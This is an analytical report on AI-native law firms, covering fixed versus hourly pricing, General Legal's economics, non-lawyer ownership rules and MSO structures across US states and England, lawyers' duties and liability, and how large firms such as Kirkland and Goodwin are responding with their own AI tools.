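A buyer can test a fixed price by asking what the firm charged for the same work last year, how long the work takes now, and whether the firm has ever billed more than it quoted. If it regularly bills more when a job takes longer than expected, its quotes are hourly estimates and the client still carries the risk.

Clients also help keep the hourly rate in use. Law firms complain to Thomson Reuters that when they propose another kind of price, the client's purchasing staff divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rates. The $5,000 price in the example works out at $1,667 an hour for three hours of work, more than double the old rate. A buyer who compared only hourly rates would reject it, even though it is $3,000 less than the old bill.

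That may be one reason fixed prices remain rare even though regular firms offer them. Thomson Reuters found that 90% of legal spending is still billed at standard hourly rates. The figure comes from Legal Tracker, its software for managing legal bills, and a 2025 index of corporate legal departments. Such departments belong mostly to established companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how start-ups pay firms like General Legal. It also measures dollars rather than the number of jobs, so one large lawsuit can outweigh thousands of $500 contracts.

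The results are similar when counting matters instead of dollars. LexisNexis CounselLink's *2026 Trends Report*, which uses invoices for work done in 2025, found that an average of 8.3% of matters had alternative fee arrangements, which include fixed prices and other departures from ordinary hourly billing. The share was 27% in employment law and 22% in intellectual property. Both fields involve a lot of repeated work, such as routine filings, and firms can predict how many hours it will take.

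Stefko's claim that ordinary firms offer fixed prices is compatible with the 90% figure if big clients seldom accept them or firms seldom make them attractive. This may be changing. Artificial Lawyer reports that a survey for 2025 by the consultancy Harbor and CLOC, an association for legal operations staff, found growing use of alternative fees. All these figures predate most of the AI-native firms' growth. Clients have since demanded AI discounts, which could shift the figures further.

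### General Legal's revenue and funding

General Legal is the only one of these firms with enough public numbers to test whether its prices cover its costs. Mohler told Artificial Lawyer in March 2026 that the firm made a margin of 40–50% on each contract. On a $500 fee, the firm would keep $200 to $250. The other $250 to $300 pays for the AI and 2.2 hours of a lawyer's time, which comes to $114 to $136 per lawyer hour, including the AI. The interviewer said the firm kept about $300, but that is the cost of a contract at a 40% margin.

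Bloomberg Law reported in July that General Legal had $2 million in annualized revenue. That figure is probably a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which would mean the firm was taking in about $167,000 a month. The firm had existed only since January and had not necessarily earned $2 million.

If all that revenue came from $500 contracts, each of the firm's 14 full-time lawyers would handle about 286 a year. Mohler says a lawyer can manage 300 to 600. At 2.2 hours each, 286 contracts take about 630 hours, roughly a third of an 1,800-hour working year. But the firm pays its lawyers for the whole year. At $114 to $136 an hour, that would cost $205,000 to $245,000 per lawyer, more than the roughly $143,000 each brings in.

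The firm can therefore make money on each contract and still lose money overall. This estimate is rough, because General Legal also does employment law and other work at different prices, and some of its lawyers may have joined too recently to have full workloads. Mohler says the lawyers earn less than they would at a large firm and about as much as in a first job in a start-up's legal department. Even so, General Legal also has to pay engineers and salespeople, so it is very unlikely to have been profitable in July.

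General Legal has raised $11.5 million from investors, led by Audacious Ventures, who expect the firm to grow. This money allows the firm to charge less than its full costs for a while, so investors may be covering part of the cost of clients' work. This is common among start-ups and may be a reasonable way to build volume, but it makes the $500 price weak evidence that AI has already made legal work that cheap.

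General Legal's client numbers have grown faster than its revenue. In March the firm had 110 to 115 clients and $1 million in annualized revenue, or about $9,000 per client. In July LawNext reported about 400 clients, which works out to about $5,000 each, or ten $500 contracts a year. Newer clients may not have sent much work yet, or many may have come for a single contract and left. The firm's retention rate would show which explanation is right. Kent Zimmermann, who advises law firms on strategy, told The Global Legal Post that he would "look hard at revenue figures, client retention" and whether the work had held up in a serious dispute.

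Mohler's target in March was $10 million in annualized revenue within a year, with 30 or 40 lawyers. Each lawyer would bring in $250,000 to $333,000 a year, enough to cover the estimated cost of a lawyer and leave something for the rest of the company. At $500 a contract, each would have to handle 500 to 667 contracts a year, which is around or above the top of the range Mohler considers manageable today. To reach the target, General Legal will need to review contracts faster, take on higher-priced work, or both.

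## Who may own an AI law firm and who answers for its work

In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm, so General Legal's investors could not simply have bought part of one. This rule is awkward for AI law firms, which have to pay for software long before clients cover the cost. Chase Hertel of Rasa Legal, which uses AI to help people clear their criminal records, told a committee of Utah's supreme court that engineers who work on large language models earn $300,000 to $400,000 a year. He said the company could not attract or keep them without non-lawyer ownership (Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, *Workgroup Meeting*, 2026).

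### The ban and its critics

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which each state can adopt or change. Model Rule 5.4, which dates from 1983, forbids lawyers to share legal fees with non-lawyers or to practise in a firm that non-lawyers own. APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who specialise in professional ethics, finds that most American jurisdictions follow both bans. The version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch also bars non-lawyers from serving as directors of a law firm or controlling a lawyer's professional judgement.

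According to the official comment on the rule, it is meant to protect lawyers' independent judgement. For example, an outside investor who owned a fixed-price firm could tell its lawyers to save time by conceding arguments about liability caps. A lawyer who owned the firm would be tempted to do the same, but could lose the right to practise for doing so.

Critics think the ban mainly protects lawyers from competition. The abstract in *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) argues that firms with non-lawyer owners would make legal help available to people who cannot now afford it and put pressure on existing firms. In *Weil Gotshal is a canary in the legal coal mine*, Hausberg (2026) considers the taboo on outside capital overdue for reconsideration. In *Navigating California Rule 5.4*, however, Abella (2026) defends the limits as a safeguard against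 commercial pressure on lawyers' advice.

Much of the worry is about injury lawsuits, where investors can profit by signing up as many claimants as possible. Mark Ashton, whose Arizona firm has non-lawyer owners and combines legal, tax and financial advice, told the Utah committee that he was more concerned about that sector than about firms like his. Business contract work carries less of this risk, but investors could still press a firm to spend less time reviewing each contract.

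### A law firm tied to a technology company

The most common way around the ban is to set up two businesses. Lawyers own the law firm, which advises clients and collects their fees. Investors own a separate company, called a management services organisation (MSO), that sells the law firm its technology and administration. Dykema's *Illinois Takes Aim at Legal MSOs* lists marketing, software, billing and staffing among the services an MSO can supply, and notes that American health care has used the same arrangement for decades.

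The law firm may pay the company for its services but may not give it a share of the legal fees. In 2025 a company asked to charge Texas law firms a percentage of their revenue for its software and support. The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 706* concluded that lawyers could not agree to this, because the charge depended on what the firm earned rather than on the amount or cost of the services. The committee had already rejected staff bonuses for reaching a revenue target and rent set as a share of a lawyer's receipts. Holland & Knight (2025) explains that an MSO must generally charge a flat monthly fee, its costs plus a margin, or another amount not directly tied to the firm's revenue or profits.

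Suppose an AI law firm pays its technology company $100,000 a month. If the firm's yearly revenue doubles from $2 million to $4 million, the company still receives $1.2 million a year, and the lawyers who own the firm keep the increase. The company's investors benefit only if it sells the firm more services or raises its charge. If the two sides reset the charge every few months, it could follow revenue closely, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

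Fixed prices make it harder to distinguish payment for work from a share of revenue. If the law firm charged clients $500 per contract and the company charged the firm $100 for each one its software processed, the company would always receive a fifth of the revenue from those contracts. Under the Texas reasoning, this would probably be acceptable as payment for work done. Illinois might not allow it, because its new law forbids fees based even indirectly on a law firm's revenue.

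Illinois's governor signed that law on 7 August 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) describes Illinois as the second state to pass legislation against investors' influence on law firms. Companies with non-lawyer owners may not interfere with lawyers' judgement or decide which lawyers a firm hires. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill, *HB5487* (2026), a law firm must also tell clients about its agreement with an MSO. Violations can cost $10,000 each or three times the client's losses, whichever is greater.

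An earlier draft would have stopped such companies from accessing communications between lawyers and clients, which could have prevented an outside company's AI from reading a client's emails. The final version instead forbids them to reveal those communications. In *HB 5487 Passes, Ushering in New Regulation of MSOs, ABS Models*, Rich and Brahin (2026) object that even this wording could apply to routine suppliers. They also object to the ban on companies setting productivity standards for lawyers. A three-hour turnaround guarantee might count as such a standard if the technology company imposed it. Rich and Brahin's law firm advises on MSO deals, so they have an interest in looser rules.

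The law applies to firms with less than $300 million in yearly revenue and to larger firms that earn most of their revenue from contingency fees (a share of what the client wins). Kirkland & Ellis and Goodwin are therefore almost certainly exempt, while an AI start-up with an Illinois office would have to comply.

### Norm Law and Norm Ai

Norm Law is the best-funded example of the two-business arrangement. Norm Ai (2026) describes it as an affiliated law firm that runs on Norm Ai's platform, but does not disclose who owns the firm or what it pays. Norm Law is a limited liability partnership based in New York. The state has its own version of Rule 5.4, so the firm's lawyers presumably own it.

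The investors' money goes into Norm Ai. Blackstone invested $50 million in November 2025, which brought Norm Ai's total funding to more than $140 million, according to LawNext. In July 2026 Norm Ai raised another $120 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, for a total of more than $260 million. Other investors in that round included Blackstone and Jeff Hammes, a former chairman of Kirkland & Ellis.

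Blackstone is both an investor in Norm Ai and a client of Norm Law. Bloomberg Law reported that Blackstone's in-house lawyers were helping to build Norm Law, and Blackstone's head of legal AI says the company is increasing its use of the firm. Blackstone benefits from lower legal fees as a client, but as an investor it benefits if Norm Ai can charge Norm Law more, which could raise clients' fees. Bain Capital Ventures is also both an investor and a client.

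Owning shares in Norm Ai does not entitle Blackstone to read another client's documents, and Norm Law's lawyers must keep those documents confidential. But an investment firm negotiating against Blackstone would want to know who can see its files on Norm Ai's systems before hiring Norm Law. It would also need to know whether Norm Law could represent it at all, since a law firm generally needs both clients' informed consent to represent one against the other.

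The partners' own finances could create another conflict. The Texas committee allows lawyers to own shares in a service company that does not practise law, which may be how some AI law firms offer their lawyers equity. But it warns that a lawyer who uses or recommends the company's services for clients may have to disclose the investment and get the clients' consent. Norm Law has not said in its partner announcements whether the partners own any of Norm Ai.

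Norm Ai also has to keep its own lawyers out of Norm Law's advisory work. It employs more than 30, some of whom build its AI agents. Ezel's *Texas Ethics Opinion 707* (2025) summarizes an opinion that a company owned by non-lawyers may not have the lawyers it employs advise its customers, even at cost. The opinion is advisory and covers only Texas, but it shows why a separate law firm is necessary. A Norm Ai lawyer can write the instructions for finding a risky clause, but a lawyer at Norm Law has to tell the client what to do about it.

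### Licences in Arizona and Utah

Arizona has let non-lawyers own and help manage law firms since 2021, if the state's supreme court licenses the firm as an "alternative business structure". Rich, Porte and colleagues (2025) explain in *So You Want to Start an Arizona Alternative Business Structure?* that the court hoped to encourage innovation and improve access to justice. Non-lawyer owners must follow the professional rules and may not give legal advice. Each firm also has a compliance lawyer responsible for seeing that it obeys the rules.

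Arizona had 114 active ABS licences at the end of 2024, according to the *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025). The state's Supreme Court granted 51 that year and refused none. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that Arizona had approved more than 150 applications. The number of active firms may be lower because some have given up their licences.

Arizona's licensed firms may include few that are AI-native. LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) reports that 64% of them were traditional law firms that had adapted their structures. A Bloomberg Law article, whose author sits on a Eudia advisory board, cites Eudia Counsel as an AI firm with an Arizona licence.

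An Arizona licence is of limited use to a firm with clients across the country. Since March 2026, licensed firms have had to provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients elsewhere, and serve at least some people in Arizona (Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reported the vote). Other states can still keep them out. A lawyer-owned firm with a technology supplier fits the rules in many more states, so it is probably the better choice for most AI firms that want large commercial clients.

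Utah began a broader experiment in August 2020, a "sandbox" in which companies could test ownership structures and legal services that would otherwise break the rules. In 2024 the state's supreme court closed the part for firms that wanted only to have outside owners. According to the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026), about 19 businesses still held waivers in April 2026. These businesses may not change their ownership significantly, and their waivers expire on 14 August 2027 unless the court extends them. The sandbox rejected roughly 90% of applications under the stricter rules.

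The sandbox offers little evidence about AI law firms, partly because it opened before the technology was ready. According to the committee's August 2026 draft report on AI, three businesses had permission to offer software-based legal services with some involvement by lawyers. One of them, Superlegal, reviews contracts. The only service approved to run with little or no involvement by lawyers never opened.

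Utah's results do not settle the argument over Rule 5.4 either. The committee found no measurable improvement in access to justice from outside ownership. It also cites research showing very few consumer complaints about the software-based services, but the data were limited and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. In April 2026 the members were reluctant to pursue broad reform. Some reconsidered in May after hearing from Ashton and Hertel, both of whom have an interest in keeping outside ownership legal.

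On 2 October 2026, Tennessee's supreme court upheld the state's ban but left room to revisit it, according to Akers in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*. The Washington Times reports that Washington State's bar association has approved a pilot programme.

### Omnilex in California

It is unclear who owns the American law firm that Leon Johnson runs for Omnilex. As managing partner, he could lead the firm without owning most of it. Omnilex has outside investors, including Founderful, so it could not lawfully own a firm in California, where Johnson last practised. The obvious solution would be for Johnson or other lawyers to own the Californian firm and pay Omnilex a set price for its software.

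An Arizona licence would not let a law firm with non-lawyer owners operate directly in California. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that such firms already could not do so before California tightened its rules for agreements made from 1 January 2026. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6156*, a Californian lawyer may share fees with such a firm from another state only if the lawyer is also licensed in that state, earns the fees for work there, and is subject to that state's conduct rules for the work. Breaking the law can lead to professional discipline and damages of $10,000.

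Investors in injury cases were again the main concern. Holland & Knight's *California Law Sets Up New Contingency Fee-Sharing Roadblock* (2025) summarizes a Reuters article that presents the law as a limit on sharing contingency fees. But CEB's *Two New CA Laws Tighten Standards* (2026) warns that any MSO payment tied to revenue violates the law, and it recommends flat fees. Wilson Elser's *New California Law Prohibits Fee Sharing with Alternative Business Structures* adds that the law does not define "indirect" fee sharing and that an early constitutional challenge failed. If Omnilex's Swiss company gives legal advice itself, a court might have to decide whether it counts as an "out-of-state" firm. Charging a set price for software would avoid most of that risk.

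### Garfield's authorisation in England and Wales

The Legal Services Act 2007 allows non-lawyers to own law firms in England and Wales, provided a regulator licenses the firm. Lawhive, a technology company, could therefore buy Woodstock Legal Services, a purchase that would be illegal in most American states and in Sweden. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, assessed the debt recovery firm Garfield, it could concentrate on how the firm would work.

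The regulator announced Garfield's authorisation in May 2025. It had first sought assurances about how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's software may not take any step without the client's approval, and it may not propose case law. Named solicitors remain accountable for the service, and the firm must carry insurance.

The ban on proposing case law keeps invented cases out of Garfield's letters but does not prevent mistakes about the debt, such as a wrong due date on an invoice. The client is in a good position to catch such mistakes but may not notice that a letter claims too much interest.

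### The lawyer's duties

American regulators set no separate duties for AI-native law firms. In July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its existing rules to lawyers who use generative AI. The main duties would apply to the start-up's server contract as follows.

| Duty | ABA Model Rule | What the lawyer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.1 | Understand the contract and the software's limits well enough to decide how much checking the draft needs |
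| Confidentiality | 1.6 | Find out where the software sends the contract, who can read it and whether the supplier will train AI on it |
| Supervision | 5.1 and 5.3 | Make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers, staff and outside suppliers meet professional standards |
| Reasonable fees | 1.5 | Charge a fee that is fair for the work and does not bill for hours nobody worked |

The duty to charge reasonable fees applies to fixed prices too. Under the ABA's opinion, charging the same flat fee with AI as without it may be unreasonable if AI makes the job much faster. A firm that still bases its price on how long the work took before AI could therefore have to justify that price. General Legal's $500 price would be easier to defend, even if its lawyers' time fell to 30 minutes, because regulators also consider what other lawyers charge for similar work.

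Lawyers must also prevent the unauthorised practice of law, legal work by people or companies without a licence. An AI agent can draft advice for a licensed lawyer to review, but a company that sends the agent's advice to clients without a lawyer's involvement may be practising law illegally. A licence from one state does not generally entitle a lawyer to practise in another.

It is unsettled whether legal privilege, which can keep confidential communications between clients and their lawyers out of court, covers conversations with AI. The Utah committee's draft cites a 2026 case in which a federal court in New York rejected a claim of privilege over conversations with Claude because Claude is not an attorney. Other courts have protected some people's work with chatbots under a related rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. A client who writes to a law firm's own AI agent to get advice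 from the firm's lawyers should have a stronger claim than someone using a public chatbot alone, but the cases in the draft do not address that.

### Who pays for a mistake

If a lawyer approves a contract that lacks a right of termination, the client's claim is normally against the law firm and the lawyer responsible. The client has to show that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer and caused a loss, and it is no defence that the AI made the mistake. The law firm may try to recover some of the money from its software supplier, if their contract allows it.

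Clients who use only the software have much weaker protection. Software companies often limit or exclude their liability in the terms of use, though Lucian Pera, an expert on legal ethics, told the Utah committee that some AI tools' broad waivers may break consumer protection laws. American lawyers generally cannot make clients give up malpractice claims in advance unless the clients have separate legal advice. For a start-up choosing between Omnilex's software and its law firm, the difference in protection may matter more than the difference in price.

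Splitting the business in two can leave the money in one company and the liability in the other. Norm Ai has raised more than $260 million, but a client with a claim against Norm Law would have no automatic right to that money. Partners in a limited liability partnership are generally not personally liable for their colleagues' mistakes, though they remain liable for their own. A client with a large loss may therefore depend mostly on the law firm's insurance.

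Most American states do not require lawyers to have malpractice insurance. The usual policy covers claims that clients make while it is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. If a young firm that is losing money closes without buying cover for later claims, a client who discovers a bad renewal clause three years later may have nobody to collect from. England and Wales require insurance and normally six years of cover after a firm closes. An American client should ask how much cover the firm has, whether the policy excludes mistakes by AI, and what happens to the cover if the firm closes.

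### Complaints and lawsuits so far

No disciplinary case or malpractice suit against an AI-native law firm appears to be public. The lawyers courts have punished for invented citations worked at conventional firms or on their own. Rasa Legal, which clears criminal records and has outside investors, says it has served tens of thousands of clients. It told the Utah committee that it had received no complaints in Utah or Arizona. That is encouraging, but the company reported this itself, and its work is more uniform than negotiating contracts.

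The lawsuits over unlicensed practice that the Utah draft cites are against technology companies. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, and two plaintiffs sued DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help. A court dismissed one of the DoNotPay cases because the plaintiff lacked standing, which requires a sufficient injury of its own. An AI-native law firm with licensed lawyers is less exposed to such claims if those lawyers actually supervise the work. Courts have yet to decide how much of an AI's draft a lawyer must read to meet that condition.

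## What clients buy and how large firms respond

Start-ups are the main market for AI-native law firms because a start-up that would otherwise sign a supplier's contract unread risks little by hiring a new firm with no track record. A bank that already uses many established firms has more reason to hesitate. Some AI-native firms also want fund and deal work from investment managers, and a few hope to serve large companies, where there is the least evidence of demand.

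### Start-ups

Law360 finds that many firms on Matt Pollins's index, including Lexsy, Vector Legal and Founders Law, serve start-ups. Crosby, which concentrates on start-ups and contracts, raised $60 million in 2026. In November, *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn’t want you to call his new law* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Blackletter, a new entrant, had raised $6 million to build a law firm on top of its own AI. General Legal's roughly 400 clients by July are better evidence of what clients buy than these investments, which reflect what investors expect.

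Large firms want these clients too. In June 2026 Cooley launched Cooley GO Lab, a service for start-ups in the Y Combinator programme that runs on Legora's software (Cooley, 2026). General Legal and Moritz both came through that programme, so Cooley is pursuing their natural early customers. Cooley says it supports more than 7,000 fast-growing private companies, roughly 18 times as many clients as General Legal had in July. It can also afford to do a start-up's first contracts cheaply, because the company may later need a lawyer for a large financing or a sale. General Legal has to make its money on the $500 contracts unless it expands into bigger work.

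In Law360's *AI Could Push Startups Into Earlier Legal Hires*, general counsel at AI companies suggest that AI may also be leading start-ups to hire their own lawyers sooner. An in-house lawyer with a good AI tool might not need General Legal, or might send it the contracts that pile up in a busy month. AI companies tend to be well funded and comfortable with the technology, so ordinary start-ups may not do the same.

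### Investment managers

Investment managers need lawyers to set up funds, negotiate with the funds' investors, and buy and sell companies. Norm Law competes directly for this work. Covenant mostly reads fund documents for investors, so a manager can hire Kirkland to write the documents while an investor hires Covenant to review them.

The only public evidence of demand is a few named clients. Blackstone and Bain Capital Ventures use Norm Law, but both have also invested in Norm Ai. A large asset manager that used the firm without a stake in the company would be better evidence.

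Managers seem to want faster work. Eric Tan, Goodwin's chief digital and technology officer, told Law360 that many clients, especially in venture capital and private equity, were "looking for more speed". This demand could draw them to Norm Law, but their existing firms are also trying to work faster. Kirkland, Goodwin, A&O Shearman and Fried Frank have AI tools for setting up funds or financing young companies.

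### Large companies

A June 2026 Law360 article gives the fullest account of large companies' doubts. In it, Whitney Stefko of Ford dismissed many self-described AI-native firms as "just humans enabled with tech" and described an "AI fatigue" in legal departments after decades of products that mostly did not work. Ford has been building its own technology for years, so it is probably harder to impress than most buyers.

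Matt Wheatley is chief commercial officer of Priori Legal, which helps companies manage their outside lawyers. He saw little adoption of AI-native firms in the Fortune 500, the 500 American companies with the highest revenue. He attributed this to lawyers' aversion to risk and the new firms' lack of a brand name. He pointed to reactions at a meeting Priori had held with more than a dozen legal operations leaders, who are a small sample but are the people an AI-native firm would have to persuade.

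Casey Flaherty, who researches legal spending at LexFusion Intelligence, had more faith in the idea of AI-native law firms than in the firms themselves, most of which he thought were "nowhere near delivering on the associated hype". The in-house teams he advises believe that such firms could win a meaningful share of companies' legal budgets, but they struggle to tell the firms apart. Finding and switching to a new law firm was already expensive, and Flaherty said that so many similar claims had made it more so. A company may stay with a firm it considers overpriced because testing the alternatives would use up the savings.

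Law360 quotes no AI-native firm in reply. Pollins comes closest to defending them, saying that the firms are not trying to mislead anyone and that the best of them are "genuinely different". Norm Law has responded to its lack of a brand name by hiring lawyers with reputations of their own, and it announced at least six partners after the article appeared. A general counsel who already trusts one of these lawyers may try the firm. But Norm Law's best-known clients are still companies with a stake in Norm Ai, so Wheatley's observation still holds.

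Large companies can also keep the work in-house. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI DIY advice* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that corporate clients increasingly use their own legal teams and AI tools in place of outside firms. Harvey and Legora encourage this by pitching directly to legal departments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026). An in-house lawyer knows the company's business and can start on a contract without briefing an outside firm. To compete, an AI-native firm would have to cost less than the company's own staff, offer specialist knowledge they lack, or accept liability for its advice.

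### The banks' demand for an AI discount

Large clients are putting much more pressure on their existing law firms than money into new ones. On 1 September 2026 Colliander (2026), in *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna* ("The big banks demand an AI discount from law firms"), relayed a Financial Times report that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi had told law firms their bills should fall because technology had made routine work faster. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026) relays more of the original report, including interviews with lawyers at two of the banks, and shows that the three banks' requests differ.

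| Bank | What it wants from law firms | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Figures on how much time AI saves them, with the expectation that the bank will share in the savings | None reported |
| Morgan Stanley | Competitive bids, and alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees, for most outside legal work | By the end of 2026 |
| Citigroup | Bids that explain how much the firm is saving through AI | Requests have begun; a new working model is likely within a year |

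Neither account names a law firm that has agreed to charge less, so the "AI discount" is so far documented only as a demand. Gretta Rusanow, who heads advisory services for Citi's law firms group, told the Financial Times that there was no formal, firm-wide shift to alternative fees yet. She thinks one is likely and expects firms to charge fixed fees for routine work and bill by the hour for complex work.

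Higher hourly rates can cancel out the savings clients would get from AI. The legal technology company Persuit puts the average hourly rate for associates at the largest American firms at $798, up 33% since 2023, which implies a 2023 rate of about $600. An associate now has to finish a task in about 25% fewer hours for the client to pay what it paid then. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, expects costs "to come down significantly per transaction", which would require AI to save considerably more than a quarter of the time.

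Another problem with Goldman's approach is that nobody records the hours a lawyer did not work. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that requests about AI savings appear in "almost every pitch", while a senior partner asked how anyone was supposed to know the time saved. Engelland (2026), in *Couples counseling at Legalweek 2026*, also finds that clients want proof of savings on specific matters and that most firms have no hard data to give them. A firm could estimate how long the job would have taken without AI, but that estimate would determine the size of the discount it gives.

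Under Morgan Stanley's approach, if three firms bid a fixed price for the same work, the bank can compare the prices without knowing how anyone produced the documents. This should work well for standard loan agreements, which many firms can handle. It will help less with a dispute or deal that the bank would trust to only two or three firms, because those firms have little reason to undercut each other.

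Some firms say their clients already benefit from AI. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, two senior managers at Norton Rose Fulbright write that the firm bills only the hours its lawyers work, so clients pay less when AI saves time. The same article says it is unclear whether any large corporate clients are getting smaller bills, since large firms raised their rates by more than 10% the year before. Both accounts can be true, because higher rates can offset the savings from fewer hours.

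A survey cited in Law360's *Clients Are Driving The AI Revolution In Law Firms* found that 78% of in-house lawyers were encouraging their outside firms to use generative AI, up from 63% a year earlier. Of the respondents, 65% expected wider use to lower their spending on those firms.

Pricing has barely changed in response. *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs* (Maloney, 2026) reports that the 200 highest-grossing American firms earned an average of 16.4% of their 2025 revenue from alternative fees, about the same as in every year since 2020. Only 11 of 75 firms in a survey by the consultancy LawVision had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI. Another 26 planned to use AI in setting prices in 2027, though that would not necessarily make prices lower or fixed.

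### Kirkland's $500 million platform

Kirkland & Ellis announced on 28 May 2026 that it would invest $500 million in building its own AI platform. Saunders's *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology* and Bloomberg Government both give the period as three to four years. It could be slightly longer, because the firm's chair, Jon Ballis, expects to spend about $100 million in 2026 and "hundreds of millions more" over the next four years, according to Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform*. Over three to four years, the average would be $125 million to $167 million a year, or 1.2–1.6% of the firm's 2025 revenue of $10.6 billion. The money comes out of the firm's revenue, so the equity partners will have less profit to share in the near term, according to Pulse 2.0's *Kirkland & Ellis To Spend $500 Million Building Proprietary AI Technology*.

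Such headline figures are hard to compare. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) reports that most of A&O Shearman's larger commitment is its lawyers' time, not cash. Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reports that more than 250 Kirkland lawyers are involved in that firm's effort, about 100 of them equity partners. It is unclear whether the $500 million includes the value of their hours.

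In the same article, a spokesperson put the technical team at more than 180 AI engineers and data scientists, but only about 50 dedicated AI engineers were working on the project in June, about 35 of them from outside partners. Kirkland would not say what return it expected, or what would make it reconsider if rivals could soon buy equally good tools.

The first product is for investment funds. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) built its "fund formation engine" with Palantir, an American data software company, for the more than 1,000 lawyers who support its funds practice. The software helps draft the fund's documents and its side letters, which are separate agreements with individual investors. It also tracks the manager's promises. Suppose a manager raises money from 80 investors, and 30 of them negotiate side letters about fees, reporting or banned investments. The manager has to keep those promises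 for the life of the fund, and Kirkland's lawyers have to know what earlier investors accepted before agreeing to the next request.

Past documents are valuable here because most side letters are private. Kirkland & Ellis' *5 Key Takeaways From Kirkland’s Fund Formation Engine* (2026) claims that the firm has more than a thousand fund formation clients and that the software drafts and analyses documents in minutes, where the work would typically take days. Kirkland offers no test results or error rates to support this, and the claim leaves out the time lawyers spend checking the drafts.

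Kirkland has not committed to changing how it bills. Ballis says the firm will "lean into" value-based pricing, according to LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026), whose full headline says the bet is about killing the billable hour. He has also said that Kirkland already prices some matters by value and that he expects the trend to accelerate. In City AM's *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir for AI-driven private equity work*, funds partner Erica Berthou says the tool may encourage clients to stop judging a project's worth by the hours spent on it. None of these statements includes a date, target or price. The firm's own announcement promises "better value" and does not mention fees.

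Kirkland's litigation practice provides firmer evidence. Maloney cites Andrew Kassof, a member of the firm's executive committee, who told Law.com that fixed and alternative fees now bring in about 30% of litigation revenue, or more than $1 billion in 2025, up from a "modest" amount about five years ago. One billion dollars is a little over 9% of the firm's total revenue, so Kirkland can make money without billing by the hour. But alternative fees can include bonuses for winning, and their use in litigation doesn't show how the firm will charge for the fund documents its new software drafts.

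Value-based pricing would not necessarily make those documents cheaper, because the price depends on what the result is worth to the client rather than on the lawyers' time. A manager raising $5 billion may be willing to pay as much for documents drafted in an afternoon as for documents that took two weeks, especially if investors are waiting. Kirkland would then keep most of the saving. David Morris, chief legal officer of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, told Bloomberg Government that to keep making money this way, firms would have to show clients that AI improved the quality of the work.

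### Goodwin's venture-financing tool

Goodwin aims to have 90% of its staff use AI in everyday work. This target measures activity, so an associate who asks a chatbot to shorten an email each morning could count towards it, depending on how the firm defines use. The venture-financing tool that Goodwin announced on 12 August is more substantial, and it competes directly with Omnilex's first American work, which Leon Johnson left Goodwin to run.

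According to a summary of a Law.com article that Goodwin (2026) posted, six associates set aside their usual legal work to build the tool. They told Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, what they wanted, and the finished tool runs on a modified version of Anthropic's Claude. It connects to Regina OS, an internal platform that Goodwin (2026) describes as a shared foundation for its AI tools, with common data access and security rules. Engineers can therefore reuse much of the work when they build a tool for another practice area.

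Six Goodwin associates were able to build the tool, which shows that a large firm can quickly turn its lawyers' experience into software without hiring a technology company. But Omnilex, or any firm with a few experienced venture lawyers, could probably build something similar, so Goodwin's lasting advantage would have to come from the documents and knowledge behind the tool.

Goodwin hopes to have 100 lawyers working full-time on new tools by the end of the year, alongside roughly 100 engineers, designers and other staff. The lawyers' time could cost far more than the firm's $25 million annual AI budget. At Persuit's average rate of $798 an hour, 100 associates working 1,800 billable hours a year could bill about $144 million. The cost is lower if the firm would not otherwise have had enough work for them, but few start-ups could afford a comparable amount.

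Goodwin's plan for the time it saves depends on demand. The firm aims to move a million hours a year to more valuable work, which it calculates as about an hour and a half per day for each of its 3,000 lawyers and business staff. Tan expects the same number of lawyers to deliver "substantially more value". Under hourly billing, clients would have to buy more advice to replace the revenue from drafting they no longer pay for. Some of the freed time will go to training junior lawyers, which clients do not normally pay for directly.

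Goodwin does not mention a fixed price in its accounts of the tool. A start-up raising its first round could therefore have to choose between a Goodwin lawyer who has faster software but bills by the hour and an Omnilex lawyer who has similar software and agrees a price in writing. If the new investors are used to dealing with Goodwin, the founders may well think the familiar name is worth the uncertain bill. Goodwin could remove much of Omnilex's advantage by quoting a fixed fee for standard rounds, since it has handled enough financings to estimate the work.

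### How old and new firms compete

The large firms' most plausible advantage is private knowledge. Alma Asay, chief innovation officer at Crowell & Moring, asked Bloomberg Government what would set her firm apart if all its AI came from suppliers that also served everyone else. Kirkland has drawn on private knowledge before. Saunders recalls that RSGI, a research company, wrote almost ten years ago about Kirkland's CTRAN database, which collected terms from past mergers and acquisitions so that the firm's lawyers could spot trends.

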